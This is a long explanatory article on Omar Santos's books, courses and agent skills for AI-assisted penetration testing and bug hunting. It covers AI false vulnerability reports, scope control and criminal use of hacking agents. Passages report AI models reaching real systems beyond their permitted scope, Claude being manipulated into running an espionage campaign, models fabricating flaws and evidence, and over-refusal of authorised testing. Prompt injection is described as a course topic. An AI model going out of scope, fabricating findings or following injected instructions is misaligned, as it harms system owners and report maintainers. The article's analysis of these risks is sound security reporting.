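# Omar Santos on AI-assisted ethical hacking and AI agents in offensive security

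## Omar Santos, the Red Team Village and the terms of ethical hacking

Ethical hacking is the practice of attacking computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find flaws before criminals do. Practitioners also call it offensive security. In recent years they have used language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for parts of the work, and then AI agents, which use such models to carry out a series of steps. Omar Santos, a Distinguished Engineer at the American networking company Cisco, teaches people how to do this. His books, courses and work at Cisco cover both attack and defense, and most of the methods would work about as well for a criminal as for a hired tester.

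### Disclosure, AI security and teaching

Before working on AI, Santos handled reports of security flaws in Cisco's products. According to an older biography on Cisco Press's author page *Joseph Mlodzianowski*, Santos was a principal engineer in Cisco's Product Security Incident Response Team and led the engineers who investigated vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in the company's products. Such a team reproduces a reported flaw, identifies the affected products, arranges a fix and publishes an advisory. According to Duke University's *Omar Santos*, a biography current in June 2026, Santos has spent more than 25 years at Cisco and now directs its AI security research, vulnerability research and coordinated disclosure. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and withholds the details while the vendor prepares a fix.

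Santos also chairs the committee behind the Common Security Advisory Framework, a standard format that lets software read security advisories. This work matters for AI bug-finding because a person or a program has to decide whether each flaw a machine reports is real and which customers it affects.

Cisco lists Santos as co-chair of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that works on building, deploying and operating AI systems securely. Cisco released Project CodeGuard, a set of security rules for AI coding tools, as open source in October 2025 and has since donated it to the coalition. Santos argued that it was needed because AI-generated code often contains insecure defaults, passwords written into the program or outdated cryptography. CodeGuard is meant to prevent such flaws, which ethical hackers look for in existing code.

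Cisco credits Santos with more than 25 books and 21 video courses. He maintains a teaching site, *Hacker Training*, where most of these are available through the subscription service of the technology publisher O'Reilly. The site also points to free practice labs and a free introductory course in ethical hacking.

Santos has gathered thousands of resources in *h4cker*, a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub that anyone can read for any purpose. They cover ethical hacking, the investigation of break-ins, AI security and exploit development, which means writing code that takes advantage of a flaw. By June 2026, Santos's GitHub profile showed about 26,700 stars and 5,100 forks for the repository. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy, so these counts measure interest in the material but not how people used it.

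### The Red Team Village

DEF CON, a long-running hacker convention in Las Vegas, focuses on computer security, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024). Besides its main stages, it has "villages", which are spaces dedicated to particular topics (Fortune, 2024). Wesley Thurner, a red-team engineer who has helped lead one, called a village "a conference within a conference" in a podcast interview (Garrison, 2026, *Episode 7*).

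Thurner's village is the Red Team Village. A red team imitates a real adversary to test an organisation's defences, including its detection and response, but the village teaches offensive security more broadly and welcomes beginners. It offers workshops, which are close to ordinary conference talks, and a capture-the-flag contest, where players attack practice systems to collect hidden tokens. In 2025 it added "tactics", short hands-on sessions around a table. In the same interview, Mike Lisi, who leads the village, gave two examples of their subjects: buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, and the security of the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Tactics did well enough that Red Team Village's *Call for Speakers* (2026) required every workshop to come with one, so that the audience could try what they had just heard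 about. Speakers may not charge for workshops or tactics.

Santos co-founded the Red Team Village and used to lead it, but biographies disagree about his current role. In 2021 he and the security engineer Savannah Lazzara spoke for the village on ITSPmagazine's *Signals From The Villages*. In April 2024, *About Omar*, on his personal site, still stated that he "is the lead". Cisco Press' author page *Wesley Thurner*, for the 2025 book Santos wrote with Lazzara and Thurner, described Santos as "co-founder and one of the leaders" and the other two as co-leads.

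By February 2026 Lisi held the top job. Lisi told the podcast's co-host, Dave Johnson, about volunteering for several years before being elected to it, and Thurner referred to Santos as one of the founders. Santos's GitHub profile of June 2026 describes Santos as "one of the original founders and leads", and Cisco's biography, as of December 2026, says that Santos "was the lead" for "several years". So Santos gave up the lead between April 2024 and February 2026. The 2025 author page would narrow that range if it were known to be current, but author biographies can be out of date. Cisco's still lists Santos as a board member of the standards body OASIS, although the GitHub profile had described that post in the past tense six months earlier.

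The village took up AI early. At DEF CON 29, in 2021, it held a panel on the future of AI, machine learning and offensive security. Handelman (2021), in *DEF CON 29 Red Team Village*, shared the recording without naming the speakers. The following year the village ran a joint panel with the AI Village, a separate DEF CON group. AI Village's announcement, *The Use of AI/ML in Offensive Security Operations*, lists Santos as moderator of five panellists. One was Ariel Herbert-Voss, a co-founder of the AI Village who had studied at OpenAI how attackers can extract memorised training data from large models. Two others came from Nvidia, where one of them was planning to bring machine learning into red teaming. AI Village's *DEFCON 30 Saturday Schedule* lists the panel for an hour in the early afternoon. Neither the announcement nor the schedule records what anyone argued.

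The record shows Santos's role at the village, but no AI workshop or demonstration that Santos gave there. The village's six workshops for 2022, posted in the forum thread *Red Team Village*, which number6 started, included training on Santos's WebSploit Labs, a set of practice exercises in attacking web applications, but nothing on AI. The newsletter tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from DEF CON 2024*, which covers the main stage and more than ten villages, has no entry for Santos or the Red Team Village. Santos was also absent from the advertised line-up for the village's August 2026 panel on whether AI would take over red teaming, according to Bishop Fox's *Red Team Village at DEF CON 34* (2026). Evidence of Santos's AI methods therefore has to come from the books, the courses and Cisco's publications.

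Despite its name, the Generative Red Team, a large public contest at DEF CON in 2023, was an AI Village event, not a Red Team Village one. AI Village (2024) described it as a hunt for single examples of a language model behaving badly. The AI-assisted hacking that Santos teaches instead uses the model as a tool, usually against ordinary software.

### Permission and scope

Owners give permission for attacks on their systems in several ways, and the arrangement determines what the attacker is looking for.

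A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a defined set of systems and report how the testers got in. A hospital might hire a firm to attack its patient portal for two weeks and list the holes it finds, with evidence of what an intruder could do through each. Lisi, a professional penetration tester, told Johnson that testers want to find the holes, check whether anyone could exploit them and work out the impact, without trying to be covert or evade defenders.

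Red teaming starts from an objective, such as Thurner's example of reaching one specific piece of data by whatever route works. Such an exercise is usually larger and longer than a penetration test, but GitLab's *Red Team* handbook page describes "flash operations" of one to two weeks, in which the company's own red team rapidly tests its defences against a newly emerged threat. A large part of the result is whether the defenders noticed, so Lisi recommends red teaming only to organisations that have already had penetration tests and patched what those found. Thurner conceded that the line between the two is "a bit gray", and practitioners argue about it.

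In a bug bounty, an organisation pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws within stated rules. An online shop might invite anyone to test its website but exclude its payment processor's systems. A researcher who discovers that one customer can open another customer's orders reports it privately and collects a fee. The shop has never met the researcher, so its published rules take the place of the contract used in a penetration test.

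All of these depend on scope, the list of systems a tester may touch and methods they may use. Permission separates an ethical hacker from a criminal, since both use largely the same techniques. Under the main computer-crime statutes, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act, an offence depends on whether the person had authority for the access. If the researcher in the example goes on to probe the payment company, they do so without permission, however good their intentions. The shop could not have granted that permission, because the machines belong to someone else.

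Automation makes it harder to stay within the permitted systems. A human tester who follows a link from a permitted system to a forbidden one has a moment to notice, but software that picks its own next step may do the same in a second and will keep doing it until something stops it.

### Language models, agents and dual use

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. With further tuning, it can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. On its own it only produces text, and a person decides what to do with the output. Thurner described working this way in February 2026. Models helped Thurner spend less time writing short programs that prove a flaw is real, and a model on Thurner's own hardware sorted through the mass of data that a red-team exercise brings in. Thurner put the gain at 20 to 30 per cent, which is one practitioner's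 estimate of their own productivity and mostly concerns models used as assistants.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. The model receives the goal and a description of its tools, then picks an action, such as scanning a website. The surrounding software runs the scan and returns the result to the model, which uses it to pick the next action. This loop continues until the agent reaches its goal, runs out of budget or a person stops it. The memory stores earlier results, so a detail from the first scan can affect the tenth. At DEF CON in 2024, according to tl;dr sec's catalogue, Joel Noguera and Diego Jurado of the security company XBOW presented such an agent for bug bounties and penetration tests. They described AI's potential to help in offensive security as still "largely unclear". Two years later,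 the Red Team Village was debating whether AI would take over offensive security work.

A capability is dual-use if it serves both defenders and attackers. For example, in another talk in the same catalogue, Mike Holcomb of the engineering company Fluor, who said he was not a developer, described having ChatGPT write the scripts he needed. Some were defensive, such as a listening service that spots unknown devices on a network. Others were offensive, including one that could remotely halt an industrial controller, the kind of computer that runs machinery in a plant. Holcomb needed the same skill for both, the ability to think the process through and describe it.

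Santos's material openly covers both attack and defense. One of the video courses on the Hacker Training site applies AI agents to "both offensive and defensive operations", and the subtitle of the 2026 book includes "Autonomous Defenders and Adversaries". It is hard to allow authorized testing while blocking criminal attacks, because a hired tester and a thief can send a model the same request, and the request doesn't reliably show whether the system's owner has given permission.

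### Three cases, 2025 to 2026

Santos's published work on AI and hacking includes three pieces that differ in who runs the model and how much it does unaided:

- 2025: a chapter of *Redefining Hacking*, by Santos, Lazzara and Thurner, on using language models to automate a bug hunt.
- 2026: the book *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity*, together with courses on penetration-testing agents.
- May 2026: the Foundry Security Spec, an open specification from Cisco for agents that look for flaws on the defenders' behalf.

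All of them involve money. Cisco sells security products, and the books and most of the courses are commercial, though h4cker and the Foundry specification are free. A security company and an author who sells courses both gain when readers believe that AI agents are powerful and that the right tools or training will keep them under control. Either belief may well be true, but each needs better evidence than the claims of people who sell the tools and training.

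## Using language models to automate a bug hunt: the 2025 book

*Redefining Hacking* (Santos, Lazzara and Thurner, 2025) covers penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties in 608 pages. Pearson's online sample of the book includes chapter 11, on the automated bug hunt. Santos writes individually only where the text reads "I (Omar)", as when he says ethical hacking is like maths because you get better with practice.

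Help Net Security's reviewer called *Redefining Hacking* a good book for anyone who wants to understand offensive security. The reviewer thought the exercises would suit newcomers and people building a training plan, but did not report trying the methods.

### The case for automation

Santos and colleagues argue that hunting for bugs by hand is too slow for modern applications. A website may combine many small services with other companies' software, and nobody has time to examine all of it, so flaws stay open to attackers for longer. Testers also get tired, fall back on attacks they already know and have gaps in their knowledge. Santos and colleagues recommend a hybrid approach in which manual testing and automated tools, including AI, complement each other.

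Their first example uses no AI. A script reads a bug bounty's published scope, looks up further subdomains, removes any that the programme excludes and checks which machines respond. It then runs Nuclei, an open-source scanner that uses templates, each describing how to recognise one flaw. In the printed run, the script found nine live hosts and reported eight vulnerabilities. Ordinary software could already do the collecting and scanning, so a model would have to improve on that. The example is a baseline for coverage but not for accuracy, because the authors don't identify the eight vulnerabilities or say whether anyone confirmed them.

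### A database for the hunt

For a larger system, the authors design a database with eight tables and use an invented flaw in their sample data to show how the tables relate.

The platforms table lists HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounties. The programmes table lists the fictional Acme Corp, whose entry points to HackerOne. Acme's main domain is in the root domains table and points to the programme, and a subdomain for Acme's programming interface points to the root domain. The subdomain leads to an IP address, the numerical address of a machine on the network. Three tables depend on that IP address. The ports table lists two numbered channels on which the machine accepts web traffic, the URLs table holds the address of a login page, and the vulnerabilities table lists "SQL Injection in login page", a flaw that lets an attacker insert database commands through a form.

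Each entry points to the one above it, so software can trace the flaw back to the programme that should receive the report. It can also start from Acme and list every flaw recorded there. This would help a hunter who tracks thousands of addresses across dozens of programmes.

One of the authors, who writes as "I" and isn't named, gave the explanation of this design to OpenAI's model o1, which wrote the Python code for it. The code stores and retrieves entries but doesn't look for flaws. The authors call it a foundation and advise readers to add error handling, logging and real tools for reconnaissance (gathering information about a target). The example is decent evidence that o1 could write routine software from a clear description, but it doesn't show whether o1 could find bugs.

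The design also has gaps. A vulnerability links to an IP address rather than a URL, so only the words "in login page" record where the flaw is. Companies often run several subdomains from one IP address, and o1's code attaches a new flaw to the first matching address in the database. The code could file a flaw under the wrong subdomain or, if two companies share a hosting service, under the wrong company's programme.

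The vulnerabilities table has no field for evidence or for whether anyone has reproduced the flaw, so a confirmed flaw and a model's guess would look the same. There is also no field to mark an address as out of scope. The authors describe the tables as holding permitted domains, but unlike the simple scanner script, the code doesn't check whether a domain is permitted.

### What the models are meant to add

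Santos and colleagues expect a model to find connections between the entries in these tables, which might include a combination of open ports and software that often had flaws in earlier scans. They also expect models to predict undiscovered subdomains from naming patterns, recognise common web flaws and reduce false positives (reported flaws that turn out not to exist). They give no measurements for any of these uses.

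An experiment from August 2025 went badly on the last point. Romy Haik of the security company ULTRARED built an automated bug hunter in which one model tracked the whole process, others chose and carried out the attacks, and another judged the results. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, it found five flaws on deliberately vulnerable machines, reported many false ones, and often failed to notice when an attack had worked. ULTRARED's conventional scanner found nearly 100. The company sells that scanner, and models have improved a lot since, but the test shows why the authors' expectation needed evidence.

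The chapter then goes through more specific uses. One is prioritisation, deciding which flaw to deal with first. The authors would give a model three public sources:

- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10.
- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will use it, with daily updates.
- CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used.

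The model would combine these with details of the organisation's network. A moderately severe flaw on a public payment server could then rank above a severe one on an isolated test machine. This ranking suits a company with a backlog of published flaws better than it suits a bounty hunter, because a newly discovered flaw in one company's website has no exploit-prediction score or catalogue entry.

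Models can also write scanner templates, and ProjectDiscovery, which develops Nuclei, has an AI feature for this. In the book's example, the feature wrote a template to detect when a site shows one user another user's profile without checking who is asking. The template relies on one fixed login session and one test user's greeting, so the hunter still has to understand what it checks and change those details, or it would miss the same flaw on almost any other site.

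Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on specialised examples, in this case known vulnerabilities, so that it gets better at recognising similar ones. The book gives settings for fine-tuning a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To save memory, it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original parameter matrix, W, and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A. The model then calculates with W + (α/r)BA, where the rank r is the smaller dimension of B and A, and α scales the correction. The book sets r to 16, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1 per cent. It sets α to 32, so BA is multiplied by 2.

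The authors don't report whether the tuned model found more flaws, but small models for this work have since become competitive. In July 2026 Cisco released Antares, a family of open-weight models that look for bugs in code on the user's own machines. Constantin (2026), in *Cisco's tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini*, reports that Cisco says they outperform Gemini and GPT-class systems at far lower cost.

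Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model relevant passages to use when it answers, without changing the model itself as fine-tuning does. Software splits a collection of documents, such as recent security advisories, into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the hunter asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and passes them to the model with the question. The model can then use information newer than its training data, and the authors expect it to invent less. But an accurate advisory doesn't show that the target runs the affected version, so a person or a tool has to check the target.

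In tool calling, a model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs, and the surrounding software runs it. The chapter's example agent, "Omar's Bug Bounty Hunter Agent", has instructions to explain tactics, help with tools and guide responsible disclosure. That makes it more of a tutor than the agents in Santos's 2026 book, which run a whole test.

The book also recommends using models to write reports. A model can turn brief notes into a structured document with a severity rating, steps to reproduce the flaw and advice on fixing it. The book counts the reproduction steps among the most valuable features of AI in this work, but a model can write equally convincing steps for a flaw that doesn't exist.

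### Refusals and invented findings

Santos and colleagues acknowledge, among other difficulties, that models with safeguards may refuse legitimate requests from authorised testers, who then miss real flaws. OpenAI has since tried to reduce such refusals. The programmer Simon Willison described its February 2026 scheme, which gives users "reduced friction" in security work once they have verified their identity with government ID. In April OpenAI added a version of GPT-5.4 tuned to be more permissive for such work. Verifying a user's identity still doesn't show whether the target's owner has agreed to the test.

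The other difficulty is hallucination, in which a model produces something plausible but false. It may report a flaw that doesn't exist or write demonstration code that doesn't work. The authors worry that hunters will waste time on these errors. The chapter's most serious omission is that it doesn't mention the people who receive the reports.

They also doubted that models could find zero-days, flaws that nobody yet knows about, because no training data on them exists. This was out of date within three months. In May 2025 Sean Heelan reported that OpenAI's o3 had found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. New flaws are often of a familiar type, so training on old ones helps. But the model found this one in only one of 100 runs, and Willison quotes Heelan's estimate of about one real result for every 50 false ones. Heelan could tell the real results from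 the false ones, but many people who sent reports to software projects could not, or didn't try.

### The flood of false reports

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, free software that transfers data over the internet and runs in phones, cars and televisions. In May 2025, curl received a report of an attack on its handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugging tool, but it named a function that did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Open source security in spite of AI* that Stenberg wasted far too much time on it.

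In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20 per cent of that year's submissions to curl were "AI slop" and that only about 5 per cent had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The project was getting about two reports a week. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, for a total of 3 to 24 hours a week. Some of them had only three hours a week for curl.

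The curl bug bounty had worked well, paying over $90,000 for 81 real flaws since 2019. But a reward of up to $10,000 also gave people a reason to submit whatever a chatbot produced, and curl stopped paying at the start of February 2026.

Other projects had the same trouble. By July 2025, Django, a widely used framework for building websites, required people reporting flaws to disclose any AI tools they had used and to verify that the flaw was real. It would close reports made up of unverified AI output without replying.

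Skilled people were getting much better results from similar tools. In autumn 2025 Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible problems from a set of AI-assisted scanners. Stenberg, who had complained in May that curl had never received a valid AI-assisted report, soon made 22 fixes based on the list. According to Brockmeier, by February 2026 AI tools had helped Stenberg find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. This supports the hybrid approach in the book. At that time, having someone competent check the output before sending it mattered most.

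### Better reports, and too many of them

Fabricated vulnerability reports to curl then nearly disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16 per cent, slightly above its level before AI. Maintainers from more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend. Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports for the Linux kernel, said these had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct.

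Volume became the problem instead. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* (2026) that by May curl was getting more than one report a day. At a confirmation rate of 15 per cent, that is about one real vulnerability a week, roughly ten times the rate of early 2025. In one stretch of October, about ten reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg's newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The project decided to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg called this part of a "survival strategy".

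The usual mistake has also changed, and is now to report an ordinary bug as a vulnerability. In November Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were real bugs that didn't endanger security, three weren't bugs at all, and one was so wrong that the suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few were confirmed. Stenberg had noted a month earlier, in *ignore the slop* (2026), that models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, as are human reporters.

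Google's experience was worse. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through the bounty for its open-source software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid. In March Google had complained of hallucinated explanations and of real coding mistakes that no attacker could reach, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Meanwhile, one of Google's own AI agents had found more than 500 flaws in the company's web applications. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Apple also limited how many open reports a researcher could have, after unchecked AI findings filled its queue.

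Google still paid for such flaws and curl did not, which may explain some of the difference. But Stenberg's early figures suggested that ending the bounty had little effect on the flood of reports. Google may also classify as "invalid" many of the harmless bugs that curl counts separately. Invented reports have become rare for curl and many similar projects, but not necessarily everywhere.

Checking reports still takes a lot of time, even when they are good. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) put the work at hours to days per report. They also quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000.

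Projects have responded by asking for proof. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google now prefers short reports that contain only a reproducer (a test that triggers the bug) and whatever else its staff need to confirm the bug. The database project SQLite accepts bug reports from AI agents if the reports include a repeatable test case. Models now often produce good reproducers, which used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a bug. The book's database has no field for reproducers, so a hunter building it today would need to add one.

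## Penetration-testing agents and their misuse: the 2026 book and courses

In the 2025 book, a person directs the hunt and asks a model for help with parts of it. Santos's next book, *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity*, came out in June 2026 and covers agents that do much more of the work themselves. Chapter 8, on penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties, is 40 pages long, according to the contents list on Cisco Press's 2026 page for the book. The book gives more space to defence, with 50 pages on an agent that investigates alerts for a company's security team and more than 60 on securing agents themselves.

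The opening of chapter 8 of *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity* (Santos, 2026) describes a move from "automated scripting" to "autonomous cognition". For decades, scanners and similar tools multiplied what a skilled person could do, but that person had to direct them and interpret the results. Santos thinks newer models, together with software that coordinates their steps, have changed this. O'Reilly's free preview includes only the first few sentences of the chapter, and the rest is for subscribers.

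The change is incomplete. The consultancy Wavestone distinguishes fully agentic systems, in which a model makes all the decisions, from AI-assisted ones, which follow a fixed sequence and use a model only for certain steps. It reports that most commercial products are AI-assisted, though vendors' marketing often blurs the difference. Santos's instructions for agents also require human approval at several points.

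### How a penetration-testing agent works

About 19 pages of Chapter 8 cover building agents with LangChain and LangGraph, two open-source libraries. LangChain connects a model to tools, and LangGraph arranges the work as a graph, a set of steps with arrows between them.

The agent's memory is a stored state that every step can read and update. It might hold the scope, the machines found so far, the suspected flaws and the evidence for each. The graph determines which steps can follow which. After a scan, for example, one arrow may lead to a step that checks a suspected flaw, and another may lead back to the scan step if the scan found a new machine. Either ordinary code or the model chooses between them based on the state.

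At an approval point, the program saves its state and stops until a person answers. If the tester approves, the agent continues from that point. Developers can put these stops wherever they like, or leave them out. *Let it hack*, a conference paper in the University of Portsmouth's research portal, presents a LangGraph agent without any. The researchers had open-source models carry out a penetration test, and the paper reports that nobody intervened after launch.

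Whether code or the model makes a decision matters most for scope. If ordinary code compares every address with the permitted list before a tool runs, the model can't go out of scope by mistake, but if the list appears only in the model's instructions, staying in scope depends on the model following them. Even the largest AI companies have had trouble keeping models in scope. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, while companies were testing their hacking skills, models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real systems. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. In *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, Pasquini and Bazyli tested ten popular penetration-testing agents and found shared design flaws that made them insecure.

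### The Model Context Protocol and agent skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A small program called an MCP server gives agents access to a tool. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of what the tool can do and what inputs it needs, which the agent's software passes to the model. The server then carries out the model's requests.

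MCP gives the tool calling described in the 2025 book a common format. Without one, developers may need a separate connector for each pairing of application and tool, so 5 applications and 20 tools could require 100 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool needs only one, or 25 in total. Every request to the tool also passes through the MCP server, so the server is a good place to check that requests are within scope.

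An agent skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task. Red Hat's *Agent Skills* (2026) explains that it can also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and resources such as templates. The model usually sees a short description of each skill and loads the rest only when a task needs it. An MCP server might give an agent access to a scanner, while a skill would contain a tester's knowledge of when and how cautiously to use the scanner and what to do with the results.

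Skills are useful to defenders too. One UK government department turned an audit of hundreds of its services into five skills, so staff could repeat the same checks on every code repository, according to *When AI leaves the lab*.

Chapter 8 ends with 11 pages on skills for offensive security. Santos has also published 13 such skills free on GitHub, under the username santosomar. They cover planning, scanning, testing web applications and devices, breaking in, and reporting. Tessl's online catalogue of skills lists all 13 on its *ethical-hacking-agent-skills* page.

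### An authorised test, from scope to report

Suppose a student wants to use these skills on a deliberately vulnerable shop website running in a practice lab on their own laptop.

The first skill, santosomar's *pt-planning-recon*, is for planning and reconnaissance. Santos limits the agent to systems that the user has authorised in writing. If the authorisation or scope is unclear, the agent must ask before it touches anything. The student lists the practice shop as in scope and the rest of the home network as out of scope. The student also sets the permitted hours, a limit on the agent's request rate, and prohibited actions such as knocking the site offline. The agent then gathers information, starting with methods that don't contact the target.

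Next, the agent works out what software the shop runs and looks for likely weaknesses. If nobody has specified how aggressive the scan should be, Santos has the agent choose conservative settings and ask. Under santosomar's *pt-scanning*, the agent produces a ranked list of suspected flaws for manual validation. In this example, the list has two entries: an order page that may show customers each other's orders, and an outdated component.

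The agent may then try to confirm these, but only by doing the minimum needed to prove that a flaw is real. In santosomar's *pt-gaining-access*, Santos requires the agent to stop immediately if the impact exceeds what the rules allow. The agent uses two test accounts to confirm that one customer can open the other's order, and saves the evidence. The component had already been fixed, so that entry was a false positive.

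A real intruder would probably go further, and a tester may want to know how far. santosomar's *pt-post-exploitation* covers this stage, including checking whether the system's logs and alarms would have revealed the intrusion. Santos requires separate, explicit approval for it and wants every action to be "controlled, reversible, and auditable". The student has already shown the flaw in the order page and decides to stop there.

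Finally, the agent writes the report. Following santosomar's *pt-report-creation*, it merges duplicate findings, rechecks the evidence and drafts a short summary for managers and a technical section for whoever will fix the flaw. The template in santosomar's *pt-analysis-reporting* has fields for severity, evidence, how to reproduce the flaw, how to fix it and how to test the fix. A final check links every finding to evidence and to the scope.

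These requirements fill the 2025 database's gaps on evidence and scope. Reports that met them would have given maintainers like Stenberg far less trouble. But the skills are only text for a model to follow, and they give it no way to verify the permission.

### The "Hacking with AI" courses

Santos teaches two live online courses under the name "Hacking with AI", each about three hours long. Students set up Santos's WebSploit practice labs beforehand.

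Pearson's *AI Foundations and Reconnaissance (Hacking with AI)* assumes basic knowledge of security and networking but no penetration-testing experience. Students build a lab and then use coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to gather information about a target. These agents are made for programming, but they can run other programs and read the output, which is most of what reconnaissance requires. Students start with public sources, then move on to scanning and fuzzing, in which a program sends malformed input to see what breaks. They also learn to connect the agents to security tools through MCP servers. By the end, they should have a full picture of what the target exposes.

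In the other course, described in Pearson's *AI Security and Red Teaming (Hacking with AI)*, students practise attacking AI systems. The attacks include prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads, and the confused deputy, in which an attacker gets a program to misuse authority that the attacker lacks. An agent with access to a company's email is exposed to both, because anyone can send it text and it can act on its owner's behalf.

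The last 50 minutes cover how coding agents collect evidence, combine data from different tools and help write up the findings with recommendations. Pearson promises a demonstration of how the agents "improve reporting accuracy", but the course outline gives no measurements. The claim needs them because convincing reports of nonexistent flaws were the main problem with AI-assisted bug hunting in 2025.

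Santos's related Pearson course, *Agentic AI Coding for Cybersecurity*, puts more emphasis on controlling agents. It covers permissions, approval steps and sandboxes, which isolate a program from the rest of a computer. Students also learn to scan skills and MCP servers for security problems before using them, and to monitor what agents do.

### Use by criminals and states

Chapter 8 includes a three-page case study called "Using LangGraph and n8n for Cyberattacks and Espionage". n8n is a tool for linking applications into automated workflows. Cisco Press's contents list gives no names for the attackers or victims. The case study may cover the campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the best-known case of its kind, but the contents list is not enough to confirm this.

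In that campaign, a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's model Claude into running most of an espionage operation against about 30 organisations. People stepped in at only a few points, as the security company Horizon3.ai recounts in *The First AI State-Sponsored Attack* (2026).

Such use then spread. AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), although people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one Russian espionage operation, an automated workflow rebuilt the attackers' tools if security products detected them. Anthropic selects the cases it publishes, so they don't show what share of all attacks involve AI. Google has also seen criminals use AI in similar ways. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an attacker, probably after money,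 who broke into a cloud system in the second quarter of 2026 and used a coding chatbot to run a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

Another autonomous campaign failed almost completely. A Chinese-speaking attacker used a DeepSeek model and an agent framework against 460 targets, with little human involvement. The agent obtained login cookies from three systems, or 0.7 per cent of the targets, according to IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026). The products it attacked included n8n and Langflow, which Santos's book covers as tools for building agents. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) seems to describe the same campaign. Researchers recovered the full log, in which the agent worked from a single human prompt and moved on to other products when it got stuck. "Ordinary configuration hygiene" stopped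 the attack.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to a similar conclusion about a much larger set of attacks. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used agent frameworks originally built for red teams, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC judged that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

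That judgement covers only the attacks the NCSC knew about. The NCSC described the current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, but warned that future ones might not be. One week later, it told organisations to reassess their risk because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the exercise contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. The NCSC still gave the fairly ordinary advice to expose less to the internet and install security updates quickly, but "quickly" now meant within hours, which many organisations can't manage.

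### The dispute over teaching these methods

The obvious objection to Santos's books and courses is that criminals can learn from them too. Santos's clearest public statements on misuse are the rules in the skills, above all the requirement for written authorisation. At the start of chapter 10, Santos writes that people must make sure powerful agents are "secure, reliable, and aligned with our organizational policies". This covers organisations controlling their own agents but doesn't address someone who learns the methods and ignores the rules.

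Security companies have raised the objection about Santos's own material. In April 2026 an automated audit, Socket's *pt-gaining-access* (2026), labelled the skill for breaking in "suspicious" because it could do real harm "if misapplied". Snyk flagged another skill as high-risk despite its "authorized" caveat, but its concern was damage to the user's own machine. Tessl's listing shows a pass for the skill that Socket flagged and for seven others. Its worst rating, critical, went to a skill for imitating intruders who use only a system's built-in tools. These ratings are weak evidence of danger, since a skill for testing break-ins will contain instructions for breaking in. The NCSC's report is better evidence for the objection, because criminals did adopt software made for red teams.

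The usual reply is that attackers already have all this. The NCSC's report also supports that view, since the tools the agents used gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. Attackers would lose very little if Santos withdrew his material, because others teach the subject too. A 412-page book from Packt (2026) covers automated reconnaissance, exploitation and reporting, and *Demystifying Agent Tradecraft* (2026), from the security company SpecterOps, introduces the company's own public collection of skills.

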